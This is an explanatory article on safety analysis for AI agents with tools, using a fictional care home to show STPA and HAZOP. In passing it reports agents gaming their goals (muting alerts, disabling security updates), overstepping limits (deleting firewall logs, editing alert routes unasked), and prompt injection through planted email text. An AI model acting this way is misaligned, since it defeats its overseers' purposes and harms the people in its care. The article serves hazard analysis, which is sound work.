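# How to find harmful uses of ordinary controls and tools given to AI agents

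## What makes an ordinary control dangerous

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses an action, carries it out by sending a command to other software or to a machine, and uses the result to choose the next one. Businesses and public bodies now let agents run calendars, mailboxes, door locks and heating systems. Some of these controls can hurt someone under certain conditions or combinations, though people have used most of them for decades without thinking of them as dangerous and are usually right. The methods for finding harmful uses come from industrial safety engineering, computer security and language model testing.

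An imaginary care home has thirty residents, most of them frail and several with dementia. Two care workers are on duty at night, and an AI agent looks after the building and the paperwork. The agent can set the heating, lock and unlock doors, edit the staff rota, change who can access which records, and decide whose phone rings when a sensor raises an alert.

Each of these five is a *tool*, a function the agent can call to read or change something outside itself. The heating and the locks are also *actuators*, devices that change the physical world on command. One command, such as locking the garden door, is a *control action*. A *loss* is an outcome the people concerned will not accept, such as a resident getting hypothermia or a stranger reading a resident's medical file. A *hazard* is a state of the system that leads to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. Leveson and Thomas's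 *STPA Handbook* (2018), the manual for a method of hazard analysis, gives the example of a chemical plant that releases toxic material on a day when the wind blows it away from everyone. The release is a hazard even though nobody is hurt, and so is an unheated bedroom on a mild night. The home controls its radiators but not the weather, so it makes sense to look for unheated bedrooms before anyone is harmed.

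The agent would probably reach its tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024 by which a server offers tools and a host application lets an agent call them. Developers download the protocol's software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The MCP specification allows the language model to discover and call tools on its own, but recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call. At three in the morning, when both care workers are lifting a resident who has fallen, nobody may be free to do that.

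The agent also reads emails from suppliers, messages from relatives, and notes from the day shift. This exposes it to *prompt injection*, in which someone plants text in what the agent reads and the agent treats it as an instruction. A chatbot that falls for this produces a bad paragraph, but an agent's bad output may become a sent email or a changed database because, as *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out, the agent has delegated authority.

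### Affordances, visible and hidden

The psychologist James J. Gibson coined the noun "affordance" for what an environment offers an animal, "either for good or ill". In *The Theory of Affordances* (1979), he describes an affordance as belonging to a thing and a creature taken together. A surface affords sitting if it is at knee height, which is lower for a child than for an adult. A postbox affords posting letters only to someone who can write, in a place with a postal service. Gibson also held that one object has many affordances at once, and that naming the object does not tell you all of them. A stone can be a missile, a paperweight or part of a wall, and a knife affords both cutting and being cut.

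Designers took the idea up, and Gaver (1991), in *Technology Affordances*, added a distinction that matters a great deal for safety. An affordance exists whether or not anybody perceives it. If there is information to reveal it, the affordance is perceptible. If there is none, it is *hidden*, like a pit under brushwood, which affords falling to a walker who sees only solid ground. (Gaver also describes false affordances, where the appearance suggests an action that is not really possible.)

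A *harmful affordance* is a way of causing harm that a tool makes possible in some setting, whether or not anyone intended it. This definition keeps Gibson's point that the setting is part of the affordance but drops most of his theory of perception, because an agent doesn't see the radiator it controls. It has only the tool's name, a short description and a list of accepted inputs. The description "sets the target temperature for a room" is accurate but omits who sleeps in the room and how cold the night is. Most harmful affordances of ordinary tools are therefore hidden, in Gaver's sense, from the agent and often from the people who installed it.

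Gaver also describes sequential affordances, where one action reveals the next. For example, a person feels that a door handle turns only after gripping it. Agents encounter these constantly. An agent that reads the rota may find staff phone numbers, which let it set up alert routes that it couldn't have set up before. An evaluator who reads only the list of tools will miss such cases.

### Five ways a harmless control becomes harmful

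A control can be dangerous even when nothing is broken. Leveson (2026) argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that software causes losses when it does exactly what its developers intended and that behaviour is unsafe in the system around it. In the five cases below, every device in the care home works correctly.

The first thing that can make an ordinary control dangerous is its *context*. At ten each evening, the agent locks the garden door to keep residents with dementia from wandering out. One freezing evening, a resident is already in the garden when the agent locks the door, so the same command that protected her the night before now shuts her out in the cold. The agent is relying on its record of the building, which wrongly lists her as in bed. A safety constraint for this case is that the garden door must not lock while any resident is unaccounted for.

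*Combination* means that two or more control actions together have a different effect from each one alone. For example, an agent in a care home routes all fall alerts to one named nurse to reduce noise. Later that week, the nurse asks for a night off and the agent edits the rota. Each change is reasonable by itself, but if a resident falls that night, the alert goes to a nurse who is asleep at home. Every alert must reach someone who is on shift and in the building, whatever else changes.

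In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) describe a similar case with even more ordinary tools. Their calendar agent can list events, change an event and send an email. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at a time that clashes with a work meeting. The agent correctly moves the meeting, but its email to the user's colleagues reveals the reason. No attacker is involved. Doshi and colleagues conclude that the risk in agents comes less from single tool calls than from how tools, data and circumstances combine. They constructed the case as an illustration, so it shows that such a leak can happen but not how often it does.

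An ordinary command can be dangerous because of its *timing*. The care home's old radiators need four hours to warm a bedroom. The agent starts them at five, and at six the care workers help residents out of bed into the cold. The same command at two would have avoided the hazard. Commands can also come too early, come in the wrong order or stop too soon. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) adds commands that are never sent, which are easy to overlook because they leave nothing in the log. The constraint here covers the state of the room, not the method, and requires bedrooms to be at the temperature in each resident's care plan before the morning round begins.

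*Scale* can make an ordinary control dangerous when the control affects more people or records than the task requires. For example, a visiting physiotherapist needs one resident's care plan, and the agent grants access to a folder that holds the plans of all thirty residents. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, describes a similar case in which a calendar bot can read everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. Scale also matters for physical controls such as heating, because two care workers can bring blankets to one cold room but not to thirty. In the care plan example, the access that the agent grants must cover only the residents the visitor is treating.

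The last way is to *disable whatever would have corrected an error*. The temperature sensor in room 9 sits in a draught and sends false alerts all night, so the agent mutes low-temperature alerts. This does no harm until a second error, perhaps weeks later, when someone mistypes a heating schedule and no alert goes out. Industrial accidents have this pattern too. Leveson notes that at Bhopal, the Indian pesticide plant, economic pressure led to some protective equipment being off, including refrigeration, and that alarms and level sensors were not working at the Texas City refinery before it exploded. This is probably the hardest of the five to catch by testing, because a test that mutes an alarm and then watches for injuries will usually find none. The constraint has to forbid muting any hazard alert unless a named person on shift has taken over watching for that hazard.

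These categories overlap. A muted alarm followed by a bad heating schedule is also a combination, and the freezing garden could count as bad timing. The overlap matters little for finding hazards, because an evaluator who meets the same hazard twice loses only a few minutes.

### Three causes

An agent might mute the alerts by *mistake*. For example, a care worker writes "turn off the alarm in 9", meaning the bedside clock, and the agent silences the temperature sensor. An outsider might also *misuse* the agent by planting text in an email that appears to come from the heating contractor. Or the agent might *pursue a goal badly*, muting the sensor because the manager asked for fewer alerts at night.

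Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate covers all three causes: misread ambiguous requests, prompt injection by malicious actors, and badly pursued goals. In its example of a badly pursued goal, an agent that must keep a system running for as long as possible switches off security updates because they require a restart. Meeting the letter of an objective while defeating its purpose is usually called specification gaming. The causes are not always easy to separate. In another scenario from the guidance, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it, although the insider has no authority to order this.

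The constraint on muting is the same whatever the cause, which is a good reason to begin with the hazard. The repairs depend on the cause, though. Clearer instructions do not help against a forged email, and a filter for planted text does not correct a manager's badly chosen target. A checklist can obscure these differences by grouping the causes together. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of security risks, puts ambiguous prompts, excessive privileges and poisoned inputs under one heading, the misuse of legitimate tools, according to the summary in TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*.

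Research has tended to focus on outside attackers. Doshi and colleagues complain that most work on controlling the flow of information through agents deals narrowly with prompt injection. *CONTRA* (2026) instead uses an automated search for harmless-looking agent configurations that lead to harmful behaviour with no attacker involved. An evaluator who tests only for attacks could pass the care home's agent without checking what it does when the manager wants quieter nights.

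### Why nobody can list everything

Writing down and checking every use is reasonable for a single tool, but harder when an agent can combine several. Invariant Labs (2025), a security research group, argues that an agent may use any combination of its tools at runtime, so a proper assessment has to consider the *power set*, the set of all possible subsets. With *n* tools there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 triples, and 2ⁿ subsets in total, counting the empty one. If order matters, there are *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2) chains of three different tools.

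| Tools | Pairs | Triples | Ordered chains of three | Subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 60 | 32 |
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 720 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 6,840 | 1,048,576 |
| 40 | 780 | 9,880 | 59,280 | about 1.1 trillion |

A patient team could work through 190 pairs in a few weeks, but each tool can be used in more than one way. If each of twenty tools has only ten settings, the 6,840 chains become 6.84 million. If five yes-or-no facts about the night also matter, such as whether it is freezing and whether a worker has called in sick, there are 32 different kinds of night and about 219 million cases. Checking them at one a minute would take 416 years. The care home has only five tools, but on the same assumptions its 60 chains would still take more than three and a half years to check. These totals leave out longer chains and chains that use the same tool twice. *Safety Testing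 LLM Agents at Scale* (2026) finds the same difficulty in security testing, where the number of cases multiplies across kinds of risk, methods of attack and tool environments.

Searching the million subsets is easier than their number suggests, however. If one pair among twenty tools is dangerous, that pair appears in 262,144 of the subsets, a quarter of the total. Most of those add no new danger, so finding the pair accounts for nearly all of them. There are exceptions because a third tool can sometimes cancel the danger, as a working alarm does. It therefore makes sense to look for small dangerous combinations, and to have some reason for looking in one place before another. But the number of subsets understates the problem in another way, because it ignores order, settings and circumstances, which caused the trouble with the garden door and the late radiators.

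### What an evaluator can gather

An evaluator can start on paper, before anyone installs the agent. STPA works back from losses to the commands that could cause them, while HAZOP applies a fixed list of prompts, such as "more" or "late", to each control in turn. Either method could identify the risk of a muted sensor in an afternoon. Both produce claims about what could happen, and the quality of those claims depends on who takes part in the analysis.

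A computer can search a model of the system far more thoroughly than a team can, but it will find only what the model contains. If the model leaves out how slowly old radiators warm, the search results will show the morning as safe even if that delay causes harm.

Experiments, in which researchers put a real agent in a simulated setting and count what it does, are the natural way to learn how often an agent would mute the sensor if the manager asked for fewer alerts. The Australian Signals Directorate cautions that results from present methods can shift with small changes of wording, and that agents may behave differently during an evaluation. In a red-team audit, auditors go further and try to cause harm through the actual product's tools, with permission and under safe conditions. An audit can prove that a route to harm exists in that product, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence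 that none exists.

Accident reports are evidence of what has happened, including causes too mundane for anyone to have put in a model. They contain little about near misses, because people don't usually report something like a cold bedroom on a mild night. An evaluator can also survey the labels that developers attach to tools, such as "read-only" or "destructive". These labels are easy to collect, but each is the developer's own description of a single tool, and the Model Context Protocol requires host applications to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

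## Working back from harm to control actions with STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from possible losses instead of a list of tools, so an evaluator doesn't have to guess which of the tools' many uses matter. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the method, and engineers use it widely in aviation and on self-driving cars.

### Accidents in which every part works

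Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe a car rental company in coastal Washington State that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. People in that region travel by car ferry, with their engines off during the crossing. When the ferries moved, the device disabled the rental cars, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived to pull the cars off. The device had worked as its designers intended, and the ferries had not malfunctioned.

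Older kinds of hazard analysis work poorly in a case like this. The analyst splits a system into parts, works out how each part could fail and combines the results, often as a chain of events. For example, moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes, the weakened tank bursts, and the fragments injure someone. Leveson and Thomas say this approach assumes that each part behaves the same way in the system as it does alone, that there are no feedback loops or other indirect interactions, and that the analyst can take interactions two at a time. These assumptions are close enough to true for a tank, but not for a care home where one agent sets the heating, decides who hears the alerts and edits the rota of the people who would respond to them.

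Leveson's theory of accidents, which underlies STPA, treats safety as a control problem. For example, if every airline chose its own best time to land at Chicago, each choice might be sensible, but the sky would still be dangerously crowded at peak times. The distance between aircraft depends on all the flights together, so somebody has to control it at that level. In this theory, an accident happens when nothing in the system enforces a constraint that would have prevented it. The cause can be a broken part, bad instructions, missing information or a conflict between two sensible commands. The idea has spread well beyond aerospace. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), for instance, traces many current safety problems to unsafe interactions between components that function correctly.

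### Losses, hazards and the heating loop

The analysis has four steps, and the care home's heating is enough to show all of them. The first is to agree on losses and hazards. Leveson and Thomas suggest listing everyone with a stake in the system, recording what each of them values, and turning each value into a loss. Residents and their families value the residents' health, so the loss here is that a resident falls ill, is hurt or dies. Two hazards could lead to it:

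- **H-1:** An occupied bedroom is colder than the resident's care plan allows.
- **H-2:** An occupied bedroom is hotter than the resident's care plan allows.

Neither hazard includes a radiator failure, because that is a cause. An analyst who listed it as the hazard would probably overlook the night when the radiator works but nobody has turned it on. Leveson and Thomas also warn against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, because the list is meant to define what unsafe means. They advise keeping the list to about seven to ten entries.

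Reversing a hazard gives a constraint, such as that every occupied bedroom must stay within the range in its resident's care plan. A further constraint is that if a bedroom leaves its range, someone who can help must find out in time to prevent harm. The constraints leave out sensors and phones at this stage because choosing a solution early can hide a better one.

The second step is to draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who controls what and how they learn the results. Its basic unit is a loop in which a controller sends control actions to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller also has a *process model*, which is its current picture of the process, and some way of choosing the next action from that picture.

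In the care home, the agent is the controller and the bedrooms are the process. The agent sends a command to heat a room, the radiator warms it, and a sensor reports the temperature to the agent. The agent uses these reports to keep a record of how warm each room is and who is in it. The manager sits above the agent in the diagram and sets its instructions. The two care workers can also affect a bedroom by turning a radiator valve, opening a window or bringing blankets. A handset alerts them when a room gets cold.

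Room 9 has a longer loop. Its sensor is in a draught and often reads low, so the manager has told the agent not to act on its readings until a care worker has looked into the room. The sensor triggers an alert on the handset, a care worker checks the room, and her report goes back to the agent.

An arrow in the diagram means only that a command or report can be sent. The command may be ignored, and the report may be wrong. Leveson and Thomas note that drawing the structure can still be enough to expose a flaw, such as a controller without the feedback it needs, or two controllers that can send conflicting commands. The care home has both flaws. A care worker can shut a radiator valve by hand while the agent keeps sending heat to the same room. The agent must also heat occupied bedrooms, so it needs to know who is in, but a resident's return from hospital may be recorded only on a paper form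 at the front desk.

### Four ways for a command to be unsafe

In the third step, the analyst takes each control action and looks for the circumstances in which it would create a hazard. There are four types of *unsafe control action*:

- the controller does not give the command;
- the controller gives it;
- the controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- the controller stops it too soon or keeps it up too long.

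All four depend on context. If a command caused harm in every context, nobody would have built it into the system. One way to find the dangerous contexts is to list a few conditions that matter and check every combination. The table below does this for the command "heat this bedroom", using the weather, whether the room is occupied, and the number of care workers on duty. It assumes that moving a frail resident takes two people.

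| Outdoors | Bedroom | Care workers | If the agent heats the room | If the agent does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing | Occupied | Two | No hazard | H-1 |
| Freezing | Occupied | One | No hazard | H-1, and nobody can move the resident |
| Freezing | Empty | Two | No hazard | H-1 if the resident returns within four hours |
| Freezing | Empty | One | No hazard | The same, and nobody can move the resident |
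| Heatwave | Occupied | Two | H-2 | No hazard |
| Heatwave | Occupied | One | H-2, and nobody can move the resident | No hazard |
| Heatwave | Empty | Two | H-2 if the resident returns before the room cools | No hazard |
| Heatwave | Empty | One | The same, and nobody can move the resident | No hazard |

The hazard in the top row stays in the table even though two care workers could take the resident to a warm lounge. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts not to cross out a hazard because a safeguard exists, since STPA is a worst-case method and the safeguard may not be there when someone needs it. In this home, both workers may be lifting another resident who has fallen. The number of staff does affect whether the home can recover from a hazard, so the rota, a different tool, needs its own constraint. The agent must not leave one care worker alone on duty unless a second person can arrive before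 a cold resident comes to harm.

Because the old radiators are so slow, the agent has to know who is coming back as well as who is in.

The next table gives one unsafe control action of each type, with the hazard in brackets and the constraint that follows. *Introduction to STPA* (Thomas, 2020) gives a sentence pattern for each type, so most constraints reverse the wording of the unsafe control action.

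| Type | Unsafe control action | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent does not heat an occupied bedroom when it is freezing outside. [H-1] | The agent must heat every occupied bedroom when it is freezing outside. |
| Given | The agent heats an occupied bedroom during a heatwave. [H-2] | The agent must not heat an occupied bedroom during a heatwave. |
| Wrong time | On a freezing day, the agent starts heating a bedroom less than four hours before its resident returns. [H-1] | On a freezing day, the agent must start heating at least four hours before a resident returns. |
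| Wrong length | On a freezing night, the agent stops heating an occupied bedroom before it reaches the care plan temperature. [H-1] | On a freezing night, the agent must keep heating an occupied bedroom until it reaches the care plan temperature. |

The agent can't always keep the constraint on starting early, because a hospital may send a resident back at an hour's notice. So the home also needs a constraint that staff may not settle a resident in a bedroom that is still below the care plan temperature.

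Some cases don't obviously fit one of the types. Heating a room to 15 degrees when the resident needs 21 belongs under "given", which includes commands that are too weak, too strong or in the wrong direction. Duration applies only to commands that continue over time. Many agent tools instead take single calls, such as one to start the heating and another to stop it. If the agent ends the heating too early with such a tool, the error is a stop command sent too soon, but the hazard is the same as when a continuous command ends early.

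Leveson and Thomas state that the four types are provably complete. That seems plausible, since a command is either given or not, and if given it can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. But the claim doesn't extend to the contexts, which come from the analyst. The table above leaves out whether a resident has a fever or a window is open, for example, and each yes-or-no condition added would double its length.

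### Tracing a cold bedroom to a rerouted alert

An unsafe control action describes what must not happen, but not why a working agent would do it. STPA's fourth step describes the possible reasons as *loss scenarios*. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, sorts them by where in the control loop the problem occurs. The controller may have correct information and still choose badly. The feedback may fail to show the true state. The process may not receive the controller's correct command, or may receive it and still behave wrongly.

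Thomas uses the Mars Polar Lander to illustrate inadequate feedback. The spacecraft's software had to shut down the descent engines on landing, and it relied on sensors in the legs to detect the ground. The legs shook when they unfolded during the descent. As specified, the sensors treated shaking above a certain level as touchdown, so the software cut the engines about 40 metres above the surface.

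The care home can go wrong in the same way. The unsafe control action here is that the agent does not heat an occupied bedroom on a freezing night. On Tuesday the manager asks for fewer alerts at night. Cold rooms usually mean a faulty radiator, so the agent reroutes low-temperature alerts from the care workers' handset to the heating contractor's mailbox. On Friday afternoon the sun warms room 9 to 22 degrees, a care worker confirms the reading, and the agent turns the radiator off. After dark the temperature outside drops below zero. The sensor in room 9 reads 17 degrees, then 14, and sends an alert each time, but the contractor won't open his mailbox until Monday. No care worker looks into the room, so the agent gets no new confirmed reading. Its record still shows 22 degrees, and it leaves the radiator off.

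The sensor, radiator, mailbox and agent all worked as designed, but rerouting the alerts removed the only feedback that could have corrected the agent's record. The resulting constraints are that every low-temperature alert from an occupied bedroom must reach a care worker in the building, and that the agent must not rely on an old reading while an alert from that room is unanswered. The analysis can also cover attackers with little extra work, because Leveson and Thomas have the analyst consider how an adversary could block or falsify the same feedback.

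### From a requirement to a rule that software can enforce

A constraint written in English works only if the agent interprets it correctly. Doshi and colleagues, whose calendar agent revealed a medical appointment while rescheduling a meeting, propose using STPA to find the constraints and then turning them into rules that software outside the agent can enforce.

Doshi and colleagues begin with the people affected, including those who never use the agent. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The other people at a meeting value prompt news of changes, so another loss is a delay in hearing about them. Doshi and colleagues then look for behaviour that could cause each loss and decide which losses are worth preventing. This process is simpler than the heating analysis, since their account goes from losses to requirements without drawing a control structure or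 working through the four types of unsafe control action.

The analysis produces two requirements. Notification emails must contain only essential details of the event, and no private information unless the user explicitly authorises it. Whenever the agent changes an event, it must promptly notify everyone else attending.

An agent could misjudge both of these, because "private" and "promptly" are open to interpretation. The formal versions replace them with conditions a program can check. The privacy rule is an *information-flow* rule, which limits where data may go. All details of an event are private to anyone not attending it, anything the agent derives from them is at least as private, and no email may contain data that is private to its recipient. Software therefore doesn't have to recognise that a particular treatment is embarrassing, only that the colleagues are not on the guest list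 for the medical appointment. The notification rule is a *temporal* rule, which limits the order of actions: each change to an event must be followed directly by one email to every attendee. This rule sets no time limit, so an email sent two days later would satisfy it as long as it came next in the sequence.

Doshi and colleagues sort the rules into four tiers, so that the user doesn't have to approve every action:

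| Tier | What the software does | Calendar example |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Refuses the action | Private data going into an email |
| Mustlist | Requires the action | One email to each attendee after a change |
| Allowlist | Lets the action proceed without asking | The first notification to each attendee after a change |
| Confirmation | Waits for the user's decision | Including private information in an email |

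The tiers can conflict. Doshi and colleagues mention a cautious policy that blocks all email once the agent has listed the user's events. This would stop the leak, but it would also stop the notifications that the mustlist requires, because the agent presumably has to list events to find a clash. They suggest less drastic options, such as hiding unrelated events from the agent before it writes the email. All these policies depend on labels for what each tool can do, how confidential its data is and how far to trust its output. MCP does not currently require these labels.

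Doshi and colleagues tested whether the rules could work together by building a model in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic. The model contains the tools and the labelled messages between them. Alloy's analyser tries every sequence of steps up to a set limit and looks for one that breaks a rule. Without the rules, it quickly found sequences in which private data ended up in an outside email. With the rules and confirmation steps, it found none, and the agent could still create an event, move it and notify the attendees.

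This shows that the rules are consistent and leave the agent able to do its job, but it is a feasibility model, not a test of a deployed agent. It involved no language model, the software to intercept real tool calls was still future work, and the check would miss any leak that needs more steps than the limit. The analyser also assumes the labels are correct. If someone at the care home labelled a resident's hospital appointment as public, the rules would let the agent send it to anybody.

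*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, suggests that most rules are easier to enforce than the two in the calendar example. It examined 126 requirements for customer service agents, in-car assistants and medical records agents. Fixed rules in ordinary software could enforce 93 of them, or 74%. Only five of those 93 needed temporal or information-flow rules, and most of the rest needed only a simple check before a tool call, such as whether the person cancelling a ticket owns it. When the rules appeared only in the agent's prompt, the agent broke enforceable ones in 20% to 78% of tasks. Checks outside the agent eliminated a large class of these violations without reducing the number of tasks it completed.

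All five of the harder rules came from the medical agent, the only one of the three whose requirements drew on hazard analysis. This fits the idea that STPA finds more constraints on how actions combine, but the evidence is weak because more than half of that agent's requirements came from prompting a language model. In the same study, an automated STPA tool produced 5,138 candidate requirements for this one agent, which would take more than two working weeks to read at one a minute. Hong and colleagues had to take a random sample of 4% to keep the work manageable.

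### Adapting the method to AI

Before the calendar study, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three AI systems in *From Silos to Systems*: a statistical model that warns of sepsis in premature babies, a learning algorithm that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They drew on these cases to write PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), a guideline that keeps STPA's four steps but changes what the analyst looks for in each.

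PHASE adds harms such as lost privacy or autonomy to the list of losses. It draws the system boundary around how people build and use a model, because developers control the data and the design but have little control over what the model learns. It also allows a component to change roles. A sepsis warning is advice if doctors may ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to follow it, the warning system in effect becomes their controller. The same could happen in the care home if the manager tells staff to leave the radiators to the agent, and the valve on the wall would then be little protection.

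PHASE's main addition to the fourth step is a set of scenarios in which the AI system itself changes. A supplier might replace the language model behind the care home's agent with a more capable one that edits alert routes without being asked, which the old model never did. Last year's analysis would then no longer describe the agent in use. A suitable constraint is that a new model must not control the heating or the alerts until someone has repeated the analysis for it.

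One researcher carried out the PHASE analyses, her co-authors reviewed them, and specialists checked the hazards. This work shows that the steps can be applied to quite different kinds of AI, but not that another analyst would have found the same hazards. *RL-STPA* (2026) is a narrower adaptation of STPA for reinforcement learning systems, which learn their control rules by trial and error instead of having them explicitly programmed.

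*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA and two related methods to a generic AI company whose own staff use a coding agent. One unsafe control action it identifies is a working stop command that arrives after the agent has already produced harmful output, because approval was slow or a warning was delayed. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and did not confirm that any of the hazards occurs in practice. They expect that other analysts with the same documents would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards.

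### How far the method reaches combinations

STPA can find combinations of control actions in two ways, even though its third step takes them one at a time. First, the analyst links every unsafe control action to a hazard. An analysis of the alert tool would include "the agent sends low-temperature alerts outside the building while residents are asleep", with H-1 in brackets. Sorting the findings by hazard puts that entry next to the one for the unheated bedroom, although the descriptions of the alert and heating tools have nothing in common. Second, the analyst traces feedback. To work out why room 9 stayed cold, the analyst had to follow the information back from the agent to the care worker, the handset and the alert settings, which led to a tool that has nothing to do with heating.

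Both routes depend on the control structure. If the analyst had drawn a single arrow from the room 9 sensor to the agent, leaving out the handset and the care worker, the diagram would have had no place for the rerouted alerts, and the search would probably have missed them. More generally, Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that a control structure does not usually capture purely physical relationships, such as how close two components are or how a fire would spread. Suppose the agent unlocks the garden door for a delivery, the driver props it open, and cold air flows into the bedroom beside it. The diagram shows a lock and a radiator with no connection between them, so nothing in the diagram points to the draught. A careful analyst may still think of it, because the fourth step includes disturbances from outside the loop.

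Shared control is even harder to analyse. *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (Kopeikin, 2024) extends STPA to search directly for unsafe combinations of commands from several controllers. The extended method looks for gaps, overlaps, handovers and mismatches in authority, and uses an algorithm to keep the number of combinations manageable. In the care home, a gap would be a night when the care worker and the agent each leave a cold radiator to the other. Kopeikin tried the method on crewed and uncrewed aircraft flying together and found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had not. This suggests that the standard procedure can miss combinations even when the controllers are known, but it is a single case, and a second analysis of any system tends to find something new.

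An agent's control structure can also go out of date as soon as the agent gets a new tool. If the care home connects a tool that opens windows, the agent can immediately combine it with the heating, the locks and the alerts, and none of those combinations is in the old diagram. The agent must not be able to call a new tool until an analyst has added it to the control structure and traced it to the hazards.

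## Questioning each control with HAZOP guide words

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts from what a control is supposed to do, whereas STPA works back from a loss. In a HAZOP, a team goes through a fixed list of ways the control could do something else. Engineers at Imperial Chemical Industries, a British company, developed the method in the 1960s. In 1963, three of them spent three days a week for four months going through the design of a phenol plant. The first publication on the method came out in 1974, according to *Automation for HAZOP study* (Elhosary and Moselhi, 2024).

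### How a session runs

The current international standard is the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC)'s *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016). The team first divides the design into parts, which chemical engineers call nodes, each small enough for the team to state exactly what it should do. That statement is the *design intent*. A part can be a pump, a step in a procedure or a clause in a contract, so an agent's tool can be treated as one too.

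The study leader then takes each property of the intent, such as how many people work a shift, and applies a *guide word* to it. The guide word "less" gives the deviation "too few people work the shift". If a deviation makes sense, the team works out what could cause it, what the consequence would be, which safeguards already exist and whether more needs to be done. A recorder writes this down. In the care home, the team would need the manager, the person who set up the agent, someone who understands the locks and, above all, a care worker who works nights.

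HAZOP has seven basic guide words. "No" means none of the intent happens. "More" and "less" change a quantity. "As well as" adds something unintended, and "part of" leaves something out. "Reverse" gives the opposite of the intent, and "other than" replaces it entirely. The standard has a separate set for time and order. "Early" and "late" refer to clock time, and "before" and "after" refer to the sequence of steps.

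Some combinations are meaningless, and the leader usually removes them before the session. The safety consultancy Primatech considers this normal practice, but its *Comparison of First and Second Editions of HAZOP Application Guide, IEC 61882* (2017) recommends letting the team suggest further interpretations. If each of the care home's five tools has four properties, the eleven guide words give at most 220 combinations, which a team could examine in a few days. A sixth tool would add 44 more. Examining one deviation at a time keeps the number from growing quickly, but it is also the method's main weakness.

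### The rota and the garden door

The rota tool is intended to ensure that two care workers are in the building all night, both able to answer an alarm and lift a resident. The table has a row for each guide word that proved useful.

| Guide word | Deviation | Consequence | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | A worker calls in sick, and the agent deletes her shift without finding cover. | The remaining worker cannot lift a resident who falls. | The rota software phones the manager whenever a night has fewer than two workers. |
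| More | The agent fills a gap by giving a worker a night shift straight after a day shift. | He is too tired to work safely. | The rota software refuses shifts less than eleven hours apart. |
| Less | The night shift ends at six and the day shift starts at seven. | Nobody is on duty for an hour. | The rota software refuses any gap between shifts. |
| As well as | A night worker is also down to accompany a resident to hospital. | She leaves, and her colleague is alone. | Nobody may have two duties at once on any of the home's lists. |
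| Part of | Both workers come from an agency and have no login for the alert handsets. | Nobody can answer an alarm. | Each worker must answer a test alarm before the previous shift goes home. |
| Other than | The agent picks the cook, who has the same name as a care worker. | Only one person on duty can do the job. | The agent may choose only from staff qualified for night care. |
| Late | The agent emails a change at nine in the evening, and the new worker reads it the next morning. | One worker is alone all night. | A same-day change counts only once the new worker has accepted it. |
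| After | The night shift starts at ten, but the agent switches alerts to its handsets at eleven. | For an hour, alerts reach only people who have gone home. | Alerts go to whoever has signed in at the building, whatever the agent's timetable. |

A tool called "edit rota" sounds like office work, and the entry in the "part of" row would pass any ordinary data check because the names belong to real workers, the date is right and the hours are legal. The guide word can prompt the team to consider what else being on shift involves, but they will find the problem only if someone in the room knows that agency staff don't get handset logins.

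For the lock, the intent is that the garden door locks at ten with every resident indoors, stays locked until morning, and lets people out in a fire.

| Guide word | Deviation | Consequence | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | The agent loses its connection and never locks the door. | A resident with dementia walks out into the cold. | A timer in the lock alerts the handsets if the door is unlocked at a quarter past ten. |
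| More | The agent locks every door on the ground floor. | Residents cannot get out in a fire. | The fire alarm releases the locks directly, without the agent. |
| As well as | The agent also cancels everyone's entry codes when it locks the door. | A care worker who steps outside cannot get back in. | Every care worker carries a physical key. |
| Part of | The bolt slides out while the door is ajar, and the lock reports that it is locked. | A resident walks out unnoticed. | A second sensor alerts the handsets if the door is not fully shut. |
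| Reverse | The tool has one command that switches the lock to its opposite state, and the agent sends it twice. | The door stays unlocked all night. | Locking and unlocking are separate commands, so repeating one changes nothing. |
| Late | After a restart, the agent's clock is an hour slow, and it locks the door at eleven. | A resident walks out while the workers assume the door is locked. | The timer in the lock alerts the handsets at a quarter past ten. |
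| Before | The agent locks the door before anyone has counted the residents in. | A resident spends a freezing night outside. | The door does not lock until a care worker confirms the count. |

The guide word "reverse" turned up nothing useful for the rota, but for the lock it revealed a design flaw that changing the agent's instructions would not reliably fix.

These tables are only as complete as the description the team starts from. Nobody's list of tools includes charging the handsets, for example, but flat batteries would defeat several of the safeguards. The standard's 2016 edition acknowledges this problem and, Primatech reports, suggests adding general prompts such as "access" and "maintenance", then finishing with a common-sense check from a checklist. Elhosary and Moselhi list other limits, including that some hazards match no guide word, that designers can find it hard to be objective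 about their own designs, and that the method covers single events instead of combinations.

### From pipes to software and learning systems

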